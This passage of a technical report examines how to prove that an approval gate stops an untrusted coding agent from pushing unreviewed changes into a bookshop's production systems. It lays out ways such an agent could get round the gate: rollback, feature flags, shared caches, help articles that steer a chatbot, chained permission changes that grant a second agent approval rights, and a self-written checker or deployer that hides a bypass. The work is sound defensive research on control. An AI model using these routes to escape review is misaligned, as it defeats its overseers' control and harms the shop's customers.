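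A proof about the approval gate needs to show that the agent cannot modify the compiler without approval, but not that the compiler is free of back doors. The engineer can pin the compiler to a digest from before the agent had any access, then include the build tools in the graph search. If the agent is allowed to update the build service's system image, the search will find that path. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, still a draft, aims to let organizations check the integrity of the environment in which a build runs.

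### What the deployer checks

All this evidence is useless unless someone inspects it before installation. The bookshop's deployer could combine SLSA's guidance on builds with the checks for commits in SLSA's *Source* guidance as follows:

1. Compute the artifact's digest.
2. Verify the signature on the build provenance, and confirm that the provenance names this digest and a build service the shop trusts.
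3. Compare the repository, the build instructions and the build options with the expected values. Reject any option that the shop does not recognize.
4. Take the commit identifier from the provenance and find the source summary for that commit.
5. Verify that a trusted repository platform signed the summary, that it names the main branch, and that it records the required review.
6. Install the same copy of the file whose digest was computed in step 1.

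The commit identifier links the two attestations. The build provenance connects the artifact to a commit, and the source summary connects that commit to a review. Both are needed, because the build provenance can be accurate even if nobody reviewed the commit.

The checks stop most substitutions, but not all:

| What the agent does | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces the artifact after the build | Step 2 fails because the digest differs |
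| Has the build service build the agent's own branch | Step 5 fails because the commit was not on the main branch |
| Builds the approved commit with an option that disables payment checks | Step 3 fails because the option is not expected |
| Leaves a compromised file for the next build to reuse | All checks pass unless the build service isolates builds |
| Requests last month's artifact | All checks pass |

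The last row is the bookshop's rollback problem. Provenance cannot solve it because an outdated artifact's provenance is still true. The deployer must also require a single-use approval that includes the artifact's digest.

SLSA argues for attestations because it is almost impossible to configure permissions so that the official pipeline is the only way to release software, and to keep them that way. With the six checks in place, a mistakenly granted permission to upload artifacts no longer lets unreviewed software reach production. The engineer still has to prove that only the deployer can install software, that it performs every check, and that the agent cannot obtain a signing key or edit the list of trusted keys and expected values. A later section covers such edits and SLSA's rule that a control must have been in force continuously.

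The deployer must also refuse an artifact when evidence is missing. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A check that never ran could therefore let a change through. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed in-toto statement that links each commit to the agent sessions that produced it, and a gate that blocks deployment if the statement is missing or invalid. They have not reported results from a working system.

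They also caution that a valid signature shows who signed a statement, not that its claims are true or complete. In their own format, the field for human reviewers is optional. In one of their examples, a review agent approves a commit, and the statement gives the result as "APPROVED" but lists no human reviewer. A deployer whose gate checked only the result would accept one agent's approval of another agent's work.

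## Influence through configuration, data and other shared state

A deployer that performs all six checks installs only artifacts built from approved commits. Once the program starts, however, it reads settings, looks up prices and loads saved pages, and the artifact's digest covers none of these. What a customer gets is a function of everything the program reads:

response = F(code, settings, stored data, caches, weights, retrieved text; request)

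The last two kinds of state matter only if the shop serves a machine-learning model. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and retrieved text is what the system looks up and adds to the model's prompt. A gate on code fixes only one argument of F, so an agent that can change any other argument may still be able to change the response.

How much configuration or data can change a program's behavior depends on the code that reads it. Some programs use a setting only to choose a background color. Others contain an interpreter that carries out whatever rules it finds in a file. Such a file is effectively a program, so a reviewer who reads only the interpreter's code learns little about what production will do.

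### A setting that the agent can write

The bookshop's configuration store holds the delivery rate, which the agent updates every Monday. Suppose it also holds `new_checkout`, a feature flag, which is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a deployment:

```
1  rate = settings["delivery_rate"]
2  if settings["new_checkout"]:
3      total = new_checkout(basket, rate)
4  else:
5      total = old_checkout(basket, rate)
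```

A reviewer approved both checkouts. The new one was unfinished, but she accepted it because the flag was off. The agent can now do any of the following without deploying anything:

| Agent's write | Is every live version approved? | What customers get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes `delivery_rate` from 3.20 to 32.00 | Yes | A charge that is €28.80 too high |
| Turns `new_checkout` on | Yes | An unfinished checkout |
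| Deletes `delivery_rate` | Yes | An error instead of a total |

A model checker would not detect this problem by checking G(live(v) → O approved(v)), because the formula refers only to versions of the code. Adding a flag that the agent can change at any time doubles the repaired bookshop model from 17 reachable states to 34, and the formula holds in all of them. To expose the problem, an engineer has to add a variable for what customers receive and replace `live` with it in the HyperLTL formula from the section on model checking. The model checker then finds a counterexample with a single write, in which the agent turns the flag on in one run and does nothing in the other.

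### Who writes and who reads

The bookshop has several other data stores like this one. Few have a review step, because most exist so that something can change without a release.

| State | Who writes it | Who reads it | Review before use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings and feature flags | Engineers, the agent | Website | None |
| Database rows, such as stock levels and book descriptions | Staff, suppliers, the agent | Website, invoicing | Format checks |
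| Build cache | Build and test services, including tests of the agent's branch | Build service | None |
| Page cache | Website, preview server | Website | None |
| Help articles and agents' saved notes | Support staff, agents | Customer chatbot | None |
| Training data | Order records, the agent's book descriptions | Monthly retraining job | Accuracy test of the new model |

The section on binding approvals covered build caches. A page cache can cause a similar problem. Suppose the preview server, which runs the agent's branch for reviewers to try, saves finished pages in the same cache as the website and labels them only by address. If the agent opens the preview of a book's page, the website may serve that saved page to customers. Rejecting the branch does not remove the page from the cache.

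Help articles are harder to control because a chatbot may treat their text as instructions. If the agent writes in an article that refunds are available after 90 days, the chatbot may promise them too, even though its code and weights are unchanged. Notes that agents save for later tasks need the same care if the chatbot reads them. Notes that only the agent reads are not a sink, since its later work still has to pass the gate.

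Training data takes the longest to have an effect. The agent's descriptions may influence the recommendation model months later, even if the shop has stopped using the agent by then. The shop can require approval for the new weights and bind that approval to their digest, but a reviewer cannot read weights the way they read code. Under the cautious labeling rule from the section on taint tracking, one unapproved description in the training data would give the whole model a low label.

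### Outages that began with data

Changes to data or configuration have disrupted several very large services without a new code release. None of the outages below involved an AI agent.

On July 19, 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed after the security company CrowdStrike sent them new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies such rules as configuration data, not code. An interpreter in the company's software applies them. One type of rule had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had existed since February but caused no trouble because every earlier rule accepted any value in the last field. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the interpreter read past the end of the list of 20 values and crashed Windows.

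Google's outage on June 12, 2025 had a similar history, according to the incident report reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had released new code, region by region, for the service that checks requests to its cloud. The faulty part never ran during the release because no policy used it. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds, and the service crashed in every region. Engineers turned off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

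A change to database permissions led to an outage on November 18, 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a database query generated a file for the model that detects bots. After engineers changed the permissions, the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software failed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. An engineer who listed only the direct writers of that file would have missed that the database's permissions could also affect its contents.

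Both Cloudflare and CrowdStrike controlled code more strictly than data. Cloudflare's software releases had to pass several gates, while a settings change reached 90% of servers within seconds (*Code Orange*, 2025). CrowdStrike had not put its data updates through the same tests and reviews as its software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5, before it had finished correcting this problem. Engineers were rolling out one change gradually when they used the instant settings system to turn off an internal testing tool. Turning it off caused about 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

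Services built around AI models have the same weakness. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours, according to the Google report in Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026).

These cases show that approved code can behave in untested ways when its data changes. Human approval of the data might not have prevented these failures, since a reviewer could easily have missed a blank field or a mismatch between 20 and 21. The failures were also easy to notice because software crashed. A delivery rate of €3.90 instead of €3.20 would cause no errors, and customers might pay it for months.

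### Treating every store as a sink

The bookshop can close these paths by treating every store that production reads as part of production. The engineer lists those stores, adds whatever generates their contents, and repeats the store-by-store check from the section on noninterference. Any store that the agent can write to and production can read needs a gate.

The shop can keep delivery rates in two tables. The agent writes to `proposed_rates`, and a release service copies rows to `live_rates` after a person approves them. Production reads only `live_rates`. The service must copy the values the person saw, even if `proposed_rates` has changed since. The preview server also needs its own page cache, and the chatbot needs a collection of articles that agents cannot edit. This separation makes the proof simple, but it delays every update and adds work for reviewers.

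Some databases offer branches, which are isolated copies that share unchanged data with the original. An agent could work on a branch and submit its changes for approval. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five database systems on tasks in which agents try out many alternatives, and none completed the benchmark. Reads in the systems designed for branching became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on the number of branches and how many ran at once. In a 1,000-step search, one system completed only 3% of the steps because it limited the number of simultaneous branches. The bookshop would need only a few branches at a time, which is closer to what these systems were designed for. A database branch leaves files, running programs and caches shared, so the agent may still affect production through them.

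### Checking formats, and what happens after a rejection

The shop can also let the agent write directly but reject anything in the wrong format. This works only if the checker and the program use the same definition of valid input. CrowdStrike's checker passed the faulty rule because it too was written on the assumption that the software supplied 21 values. The company has since corrected the checker and added a check to the interpreter. After its November outage, Cloudflare decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as users' input.

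A rejected write can still affect production. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company's systems now keep using the last good configuration where possible. If there is none, some run without one, which engineers call failing open. Google likewise planned to let requests through when one of its policy checks fails. These choices are meant to keep services running, but an untrusted agent can exploit them. It can force a return to old settings, as described in the section on taint tracking, or disable a security check that fails open by sending data the check cannot read. The bookshop can reasonably keep the last approved delivery rate after a bad write, but a check for approval has to refuse the change when anything goes wrong.

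Cloudflare also built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverts changes that cause problems. Staged release limits the damage from a bad write but does not replace human approval. If an agent wrote a wrong price, for example, the monitors would have to detect the error, and the first customers would pay that price before the change was reverted.

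### Limiting how much a setting can carry

Research on secrecy offers a way to measure how much influence remains after a format check. If a program always gives the same output for the same inputs, one run can reveal at most log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of possible outputs. *NIFuzz* (2025) illustrates this with a program that has four possible outputs and so can reveal at most two bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the limit holds whatever the probabilities of the secrets.

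The same calculation applies to integrity if the agent is the sender and production is the receiver. A setting with k allowed values carries at most log₂ k bits per write.

| Setting | Allowed values | Most bits per write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature flag | 2 | 1 |
| Delivery rate from €1.00 to €10.00, in whole cents | 901 | 9.8 |
| Banner of 100 characters, each from a set of 64 | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 |

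A series of n writes can carry at most n × log₂ k bits, so a year of weekly delivery rates could carry about 510 bits. This total matters only if production keeps old rates or acts on them. The timing of a write can also carry information, as a later section discusses.

A small k is useful mainly because a person can examine every possibility in advance. The reviewer can test the shop with `new_checkout` on and off, then let the agent choose. This stops working when settings interact, because 20 on/off flags have 1,048,576 combinations. If the configuration store allows at most one flag to differ from an approved starting point, only 21 combinations remain.

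The number of bits does not measure harm. A one-bit flag that turns off payment checks could cost the shop far more than a 600-bit banner with a spelling mistake. Limits on the size of each change can also be inadequate, because small changes add up. If the agent may raise the delivery rate by 10% a week, it can raise a €3.20 rate above €10 in 12 weeks, so the shop needs a fixed maximum as well.

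### Flow rules inside the database

A format check examines a value but not where it came from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes Data Flow Control, which makes the database enforce rules about the origins of data. Data Flow Control relies on provenance, which here means the record of which input rows contributed to each row a query produces.

In one of their examples, every table has a column called `sanitized`. Rows written by users or agents start as false, and a validation step can change them to true. The database then removes any result row derived even partly from an unsanitized row. Their example also accepts an automatic pattern check as validation, but for an approval gate, only a reviewer's decision should be able to change the column.

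This rule blocks the agent's data but not all of the agent's influence. Suppose the website displays the average rating of each book and the agent adds one unapproved rating. Because the average now includes an unapproved row, the database removes the whole result and the book appears to have no rating. The website can avoid this by filtering out unapproved rows before it calculates the average. The 2025 proposal left automatic filtering by the database during a query to future work.

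A fuller version, which Summers and Wu (2026) presented in *Data Flow Control*, can protect a table as a sink. The bookshop could write:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED approved_rates A
SINK live_rates L
CONSTRAINT A.parcel = L.parcel AND A.rate = L.rate
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every row that a query writes to `live_rates` must now come from a row in `approved_rates` with the same parcel type and rate. Otherwise, the database cancels the query. If the agent tries to write €32.00 directly, the write fails because the new row doesn't come from an approved one.

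Without `REQUIRED`, the rule applies only to queries that read `approved_rates`, so the agent could avoid it by writing a rate directly. If the constraint compared only the parcel types, the agent could select an approved row and multiply its rate by ten. Even the full rule covers only inserts and updates, so the shop needs ordinary permissions to stop the agent from deleting rates or writing to `approved_rates`. The agent could also restore last year's rate if its approval is still in the table, much as it could roll back the code.

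For plain copying, the shop could get the same protection by letting only the release service write to `live_rates`. Flow rules are more useful when the agent has to transform data. For example, a rule could let the agent adjust approved prices by up to 20%.

Recording full provenance can make queries up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu avoid this by adding the rule check to the query itself, and the average overhead on a standard benchmark was close to zero across five database systems. The method covers only queries in which extra input rows can never remove a result, so it excludes a query such as "books with no complaints". It also checks one query at a time, so if the agent reads a price, passes it through its model and writes the answer in a later query, the database has no record of where that answer came from.

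*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by treating each tool call as a row that the agent tries to insert. When a rule blocks a call, the agent can try again with a database query that selects the call's arguments from permitted tables, which makes their origin explicit. Across four benchmarks, this reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. A language model drafted most of the task-specific rules and people checked them, so the results depend partly on how well the rules matched the tasks. The method does not cover data flows inside the tools.

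### When nobody can review every write

Suppose the bookshop's agent updates 50,000 stock levels a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take 139 hours. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, according to the 2025 proposal for Data Flow Control. The shop therefore needs a way to approve many writes at once.

A reviewer can approve a program instead of its output. For example, the agent could write a script that reads the carriers' price lists and updates the delivery rates. Once approved, the script can run every Monday without the agent. The agent then influences the rates only through code that the reviewer has approved, but the price lists become an untrusted source that needs its own limits.

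Where the agent has to choose the values itself, a person can approve the permitted set in advance, such as stock levels between 0 and 500. This changes what the proof establishes. With A as the approved set, the requirement becomes, for every value s,

G(used(s) → (O approved(s) or s ∈ A)).

Someone approved either the value or a set that contains it. The agent could still mark every book as out of stock, because 0 is in the set. The shop could limit how many books may reach zero in one day.

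A reviewer could also approve a day's updates as a batch, after looking at the largest changes and the totals. Reviewed code has to calculate that summary, since the agent could leave out a bad row, and the approval has to include a digest of the whole batch. Checking a random sample after the updates go live takes less work but can't block a bad update, and a 1% sample would miss a single bad row 99% of the time.

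Another language model could review the writes, but the evidence is mixed. In a test by Summers and Wu, GPT-5.2 correctly judged all 1,000 updates against a simple rule about which status may follow which, but the database made the same checks about 100 times faster. Ang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether queries broke simple rules about averages, and showed them only the first 100 rows of results. The models scored 0.4 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Newer models may do better, but no model can reliably judge an average from a fraction of the data. A model's approval would also have to count as an automatic gate rather than human approval.

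None of these substitutes works well for the chatbot's help articles, because no range or list separates a correct article from a misleading one. But the agent might write only five articles a day, few enough for a person to read each one.

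## When the agent can change the gate itself

Many of the rules in the bookshop's approval gate are stored in ordinary files. One lists the reviewers, another specifies what the build service runs, and a third sets who may write to which store. If these files are in the same repository as the shop's code, an agent that can propose a rounding fix can also propose adding a reviewer. Hossen's one-line edit, which lowered the number of required approvals to zero, was a change of this kind.

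Agents already edit the files that control automatic testing and deployment. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined about 33,600 changes that five coding agents proposed on GitHub. About 7% of them edited these files, and maintainers merged 68% of those, compared with 72% of the rest. Builds succeeded about equally often with and without such edits, and Ghaleb suggests that most of the edits may not need extra scrutiny. But a successful build doesn't show that the gate is intact, because a workflow that deploys without approval can still build. Agents also run inside workflows. *GHAgentCI* (2026) collected the histories of more than 15,000 workflow files with signs of agent use.

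### An induction over configurations

Let a configuration c be everything that determines how the gate works, including the workflow files, reviewer list, permission rules and checking tools. Let P(c) mean that, while c is in force, nothing the agent produces reaches production without an authorized person's approval. The methods described so far prove P for one configuration. If the configuration can change, the engineer needs an inductive argument:

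- **Start.** P(c₀) holds for the current configuration c₀.
- **Step.** If P(c) holds and the gate accepts a change from c to c′, then P(c′) holds.

Together, these two statements show that P holds for every configuration the shop can reach. But the second statement is false for an ordinary gate, because a reviewer can approve any change, including one that deletes the approval rule. So the gate must accept a new configuration c′ only if a checker has also proved P(c′).

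Even this condition is too weak, because it allows a change that removes the checker but keeps the approval rule. P(c′) still holds, so the checker accepts the change, and the next change can delete the approval rule without any proof. The property to preserve must therefore require both that P(c) holds and that the gate accepts a new configuration only after a proof that both requirements will still hold.

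An approval can also outlast the rules it was given under. Suppose any employee may approve edits to a help page, and one approves the agent's edit on Monday. On Tuesday the shop starts to read delivery rates from that page and requires the pricing manager to approve edits to it. If Monday's approval still counts, the edit can go live without the manager's approval, although P holds for both sets of rules. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes binding each approval to a digest of the rules and comparing the digests again immediately before deployment.

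### Three reasonable changes

Over three months, the agent proposes the following changes, and an authorized person approves each one.

| Change | Reason | Why it is safe alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The repository accepts approvals from everyone listed as "senior" in the staff directory | People who leave lose their approval rights at once | Only managers can edit the directory |
| The directory copies job titles from a team spreadsheet every night | Managers no longer enter titles twice | Titles do not confer approval rights |
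| The agent may edit the spreadsheet | It can maintain the holiday schedule | No other system reads the spreadsheet |

Any two of these changes are safe together, but all three let the agent list a second agent's account as "senior". From the next morning, that account can approve the first agent's code. Rights have leaked much as they did in the section on permissions, except that here a person approved every step.

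Approving a change to the gate is therefore not enough. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that human approval addresses whether one action is acceptable when proposed, not whether the path leading to it already contains a violation. The shop has to prove the property again for the resulting configuration. The graph search must also delete only the people entitled to approve, not everyone on the reviewer list. Otherwise it would delete the second agent's account too and miss the new route.

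*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment on agents that edit their own instructions. An external gate kept a new instruction only if it improved performance on the task that had failed and did not make performance on protected tasks much worse. The gate rejected 383 proposals over 16 pairs of runs, and harm to other tasks was common enough to affect its decisions.

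The proof has to be automatic because gates change often. According to *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), maintainers modify 7.3% of workflow files each week, or about seven files a week for a company with 100.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, the AI architect Soni (2026) reports such repeated checks for Antahkarana, a system that runs agents. Its main invariant is that no action takes place without a matching single-use token, which a control component issues after allowing the action. Soni checked this on a model with 291 states and repeated the check at each of six later releases, which added features such as memory and sub-agents. The invariant held every time and did not have to be changed. As Soni acknowledges, this does not prove that every future change will preserve it. The models are also small, and Soni evaluated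 his own system.

Antahkarana is allowed to make its own policy stricter, but a person must merge any change that loosens it. A program decides whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of how the proposer labels it. This rule fits the graph search, since removing an arrow can never create a route to production. However, removing a line from a policy file can add an arrow if the line denied access. An agent that is allowed to tighten the rules could also remove reviewers until nobody can approve a security fix, which would violate noninterference even though P would still hold.

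### A higher integrity level for the gate

The bookshop needs a third integrity label, above low and high, for everything that determines the gate's decisions. A code reviewer can raise a change from low to high, but only the gate's owners can raise it to the top level. Under Biba's rules, the website's program could not write to the reviewer list either, so an attacker who took over the website could not add a reviewer.

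Labeling only the obvious files would miss the three-change problem. Once the reviewer list depends on the staff directory, the directory needs the top label, and once the directory copies the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet needs it too. The third change would then let the agent write to an object with the top label, which a simple label check can reject. To find the objects that need this label, the engineer starts at the gate's decision and traces its dependencies backwards, repeating this after every change.

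No owner should be able to change the gate's rules alone. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that on platforms such as GitHub, anyone who may change a repository's rules can do so without a second person's consent. An attacker with one such account can switch off a rule, make a forbidden change and switch the rule back on. The paper's system, gittuf, can require several owners to agree to each policy change. Owners can approve these changes with separate credentials, so stealing an engineer's everyday key does not give control of the rules. Gittuf also records policy changes in a signed, append-only log, and any developer can check the repository's history against it.

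PALÆMON, the system in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), gives each policy a board and typically requires f + 1 members to approve a change, so at least one honest member has agreed if at most f are dishonest. Some members can have a veto, and a member can be a program that analyzes code. The bookshop could make its checker a board member with a veto, so that every change to the gate needs both human approval and a proof.

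The checker must also run from a version that the proposed change cannot modify. If it runs from the agent's branch, the agent can weaken the checker in the same change being checked. The shop should run the version already in force and treat the proposed configuration only as data. Koch's design similarly freezes the rules during a check, so a team whose change fails can propose looser rules only for later changes.

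*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (Courtès, 2022) describes how GNU Guix, a system for distributing software, applies this principle to signatures. A commit is authentic only if each of its parent commits already lists the signer's key as authorized, so a commit cannot authorize the key that signs it. The rule restricts who can change the list of keys but doesn't check whether the new list is safe. An authorized developer could add the agent's key in one commit, and the agent could then sign the next.

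### Emergency overrides

If the payment page fails at 3 a.m. and only one engineer is awake, a rule that requires two approvals could keep the shop closed until morning. Organizations often let an administrator bypass the gate in such cases. A model without the bypass describes a stricter gate than the real one, so the engineer should include it as a path of its own. The requirement then becomes, for every version v,

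G(live(v) → O(approved(v) ∨ overridden(v))).

Each override should name one version, the person responsible and an expiry time, and the system should log it where nobody can delete the entry. The agent must not be able to issue an override. If an alarm makes overrides available, the engineer should check whether the agent can trigger that alarm.

Koch proposes recording such a decision as "waived" instead of "pass". Some controls cannot be waived, including identity checks, the link between a decision and an exact artifact, and the integrity of the gate. The engineer could therefore skip the second review for one version but could not switch off the gate. Koch has not tested the design in production. The overridden version may stay live after the override expires, so the shop still needs to review it the next day.

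### Why a lapse restarts the claim

SLSA requires continuity for every control that an organization claims to enforce. The claim starts at a particular revision of the code, and if anyone adds a revision while the control is off, the claim has to start again from a later one. Suppose the bookshop turns on two-person review after revision a, then switches it off for ten minutes:

| Revision | Two-person review | Claim |
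| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Off | None |
| b | On | Starts at b |
| c | On | Continues from b |
| d | Off | Broken |
| e | On | Starts again at e |

Switching the control back on restores the rules, but revision e still contains whatever entered the code in d. SLSA's guarantees don't cover revisions before the new start. To make the inductive argument work again, the shop therefore has to re-establish the starting point by reviewing everything that changed during the lapse.

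Removing revision d may not be enough, because its code could have copied a password or changed a delivery rate while it was live. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that edit their own instructions. Restoring the old instructions does not erase memories the agent formed under the new ones.

SLSA allows one exception to continuity, for removing content from a repository's history to meet legal or privacy requirements. It recommends that an administrator and another trusted person both take part, but lets the organization keep the log private. The bookshop's model should also include this route, since whoever controls it can rewrite the record of what people approved.

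### Noninterference under a changing policy

The definitions of noninterference in the earlier section assume a fixed set of arrows. Goguen and Meseguer also proposed conditional noninterference, in which a ban applies only after certain earlier actions. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) lets the condition depend on later actions too. A condition φ(α, a, α′) determines whether the purge deletes an action a, where α is the actions before a and α′ is the actions after it.

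For example, the bookshop could ban the agent's writes from affecting production unless an approval follows. Zhang proves that conditions on later actions can express every intransitive policy. A condition on earlier actions could ban new delivery rates once an administrator has declared a holiday freeze. Such rules can conflict. For instance, one rule might let the agent influence production through the gate while another bans the gate from influencing production. Zhang gives consistency conditions that expose these conflicts.

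*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* instead lets the arrows depend on past actions and shows that such a policy can have two meanings. Suppose an administrator's action p adds an arrow from the agent to the website, and the agent's action a then changes the website's banner. Without p, a has no effect. The policy never has an arrow from the administrator to the agent or the website.

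The system is secure under the permissive reading because the agent had permission when it acted. It is insecure under the prohibitive reading because the banner depends on p and the administrator is not allowed to influence the website. The two definitions extend the record from TA-security differently. The permissive record includes an action if the arrow exists when the action occurs. The prohibitive record includes it only if the combined information of the acting and receiving domains is enough to establish that the arrow exists. In the example it is not enough, because neither domain is allowed to receive information about p.

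A policy is local if the combined information of any two domains always determines whether the first may influence the second. The paper proves that the two readings agree on every system if and only if the policy is local, ignoring arrows from domains that never act. Fixed policies are local, and for them both readings reduce to TA-security. A policy is also local if one authority's actions alone determine the arrows and that authority may influence every domain.

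The bookshop can meet this last condition if only the gate's owners can set the rules and every component can see the current ones. Each approval must name the exact new configuration. If an approval instead means "accept whatever is on the branch", the agent can also help set the rules by writing to that branch.

Two earlier alternatives to these definitions, by Leslie and by Eggert and colleagues, both reduce to Rushby's version when the policy is fixed, so they miss the case in which two agents' timing set the free-delivery threshold. The prohibitive reading has a practical advantage for a gate that changes often, because adding an arrow to the policy never makes a secure system insecure, whereas it can under the permissive reading.

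All these definitions test whether a system obeys its policy, not whether the policy is good. If the gate's owners add an arrow from the agent to production, the policy permits unreviewed deployments. The system can then satisfy every definition, but the shop still has to prove P(c′).

### When the agent helps write the checker

A faulty checker might accept every configuration. Soni guards against this by testing the checker on deliberately broken models, which it must reject. In one, an action can bypass the control component, and the checker finds a four-step counterexample. These tests would catch a checker that accepts everything, but an agent that has seen the broken models could write a checker that rejects all of them and still accepts the agent's own route around the gate.

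A better approach is to separate finding a proof from checking it. For the graph search, a proof can be a set S of nodes that satisfies three conditions:

1. S contains every agent.
2. S does not contain production.
3. Every arrow that starts in S leads either to another node in S or to a person entitled to approve the change.

Any route from an agent to production has to leave S, and it can leave only through such a person. A program of a few dozen lines can check these conditions by looking at each arrow once. The agent may write the much larger program that searches for S, because the small checker rejects a wrong answer. If the search fails to find a valid set, the change has to wait, but no new path opens. After the three changes in the earlier example, no valid set exists, because S would have to include the spreadsheet, the directory, the reviewer list, the main branch that the list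 controls, and production.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq have a similar design, in which a small kernel checks the proofs produced by larger programs. The compiler that builds the kernel also has to be trustworthy. Guix reduces the risk of a back door like Thompson's by building its compilers from source. It once started from about 250 MiB of programs that nobody could audit, and according to Courtès it has been able to start from a few hundred bytes since May 2022.

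The small checker checks whether the conclusion follows from the graph, but not whether the graph is complete or whether the three conditions express what the shop wants. Another program has to read the configuration files and produce the list of arrows. If the agent writes that program and the program omits the nightly copy from the spreadsheet to the directory, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong graph. The program that produces the graph, the statement of the requirement and the small checker therefore all need the top integrity label.

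## From a verified model to the deployed infrastructure

A proof about the bookshop's approval gate covers a model, such as a graph or a set of states, while production runs on real servers and other companies' services. To apply the conclusion to production, an engineer has to show that the model allows everything the real system does. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. It is enough to carry over most properties, but not noninterference.

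### What refinement keeps and what it can lose

Let A be the abstract model and C the implementation. Write A(s, α) for the set of results that the model allows when the actions α start from state s, and C(s, α) for the results that the implementation can produce. C refines A if, for every s and α,

C(s, α) ⊆ A(s, α).

A model usually leaves some choices open. Safety properties, which require that something never happens in any run, still hold after the programmer makes those choices. Each run of the implementation is also a run of the model, so if no run of the model puts an unapproved version live, no run of the implementation does either.

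Noninterference compares runs, so an implementation that removes some of the model's runs can break it. Suppose the reviewer has approved builds 41 and 42, and build 42 closes a security hole. The model lets the deployer install any approved build. The agent may tag builds, but the tags have no effect in the model. The programmer needs a rule for choosing between approved builds, and makes the deployer install the one the agent tagged last. The agent can then keep the security hole open by tagging build 41 last.

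| Agent's last tag | Builds the model allows | Build the implementation installs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build 41 | 41 or 42 | 41 |
| Build 42 | 41 or 42 | 42 |

This is a legal refinement, because the model allows every result in the last column. The formula G(live(v) → O approved(v)) still holds. The tag doesn't affect which builds the model allows to go live, but in the implementation it alone determines which one does. The agent can therefore choose which build runs in production, and it can keep the security hole open by tagging build 41.

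Researchers call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives an even smaller example about secrecy. The specification allows an operation to return either true or false, so an implementation that returns the bits of a private key, one per call, is valid. Jaeger and Hardin explain that refinement concerns what the results are, while confidentiality limits what the results may depend on. Integrity limits dependence in the same way. In their examples, a malicious developer exploits the freedom in a specification and still delivers a machine-checked proof of compliance. If the bookshop asks the agent to write the deployer, the agent could do the same.

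Even a safety property is guaranteed only at the level of detail that the proof covers. In another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, an airlock's two doors must never be open together. They specify it in the B method, a system for deriving programs from specifications, which requires such a rule to hold before and after each operation but not during it. A valid implementation of "open door 1" can therefore open door 2 as well, wait, and lock it again. Similarly, a deployer could run an unapproved build for a minute and restore the approved one before the operation ends.

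### Relations that preserve noninterference

The most direct remedy is a model that settles every choice whose outcome someone can observe. For example, the bookshop's engineer could specify "install the most recently approved build". The HyperLTL formula from the section on model checking already rules out models that leave this choice open. The drawback is that the model has to specify details that models normally omit. Jaeger and Hardin consider complete specifications impractical as a general solution, partly because a change in how a program stores its data can reopen a choice. For instance, a program that stores an unordered set as a list has to put the elements in some order.

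Systems whose parts run at the same time need more. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a message service that adds one to a counter of attempts before it checks whether the sender may send the message. If the sender may not, the service subtracts one. The counter is the same before and after, but a program on another processor can detect the change. The bookshop would have this fault if its release service wrote the agent's delivery rate to the live table, looked for an approval, and restored the old rate when it found none. Customers who paid in between would have been charged €32.00.

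Sun and colleagues prevent this with a stricter relation between the implementation and the model. Each step of the implementation must be one of two kinds:

- A silent step changes nothing that any party can observe.
- An action step corresponds to one particular step of the model, and the same party takes both.

A party must also be able to distinguish two states of the implementation exactly when it can distinguish the corresponding states of the model. Sun and colleagues prove that the implementation then satisfies Rushby's unwinding conditions if the model does. An earlier method did not require the same party to take a step in the implementation and the matching step in the model. It could therefore accept a forbidden message from one program because the model allowed another program to send a message with the same effect. At the bookshop, it could accept a deployment ordered by the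 agent because the gate could have ordered it.

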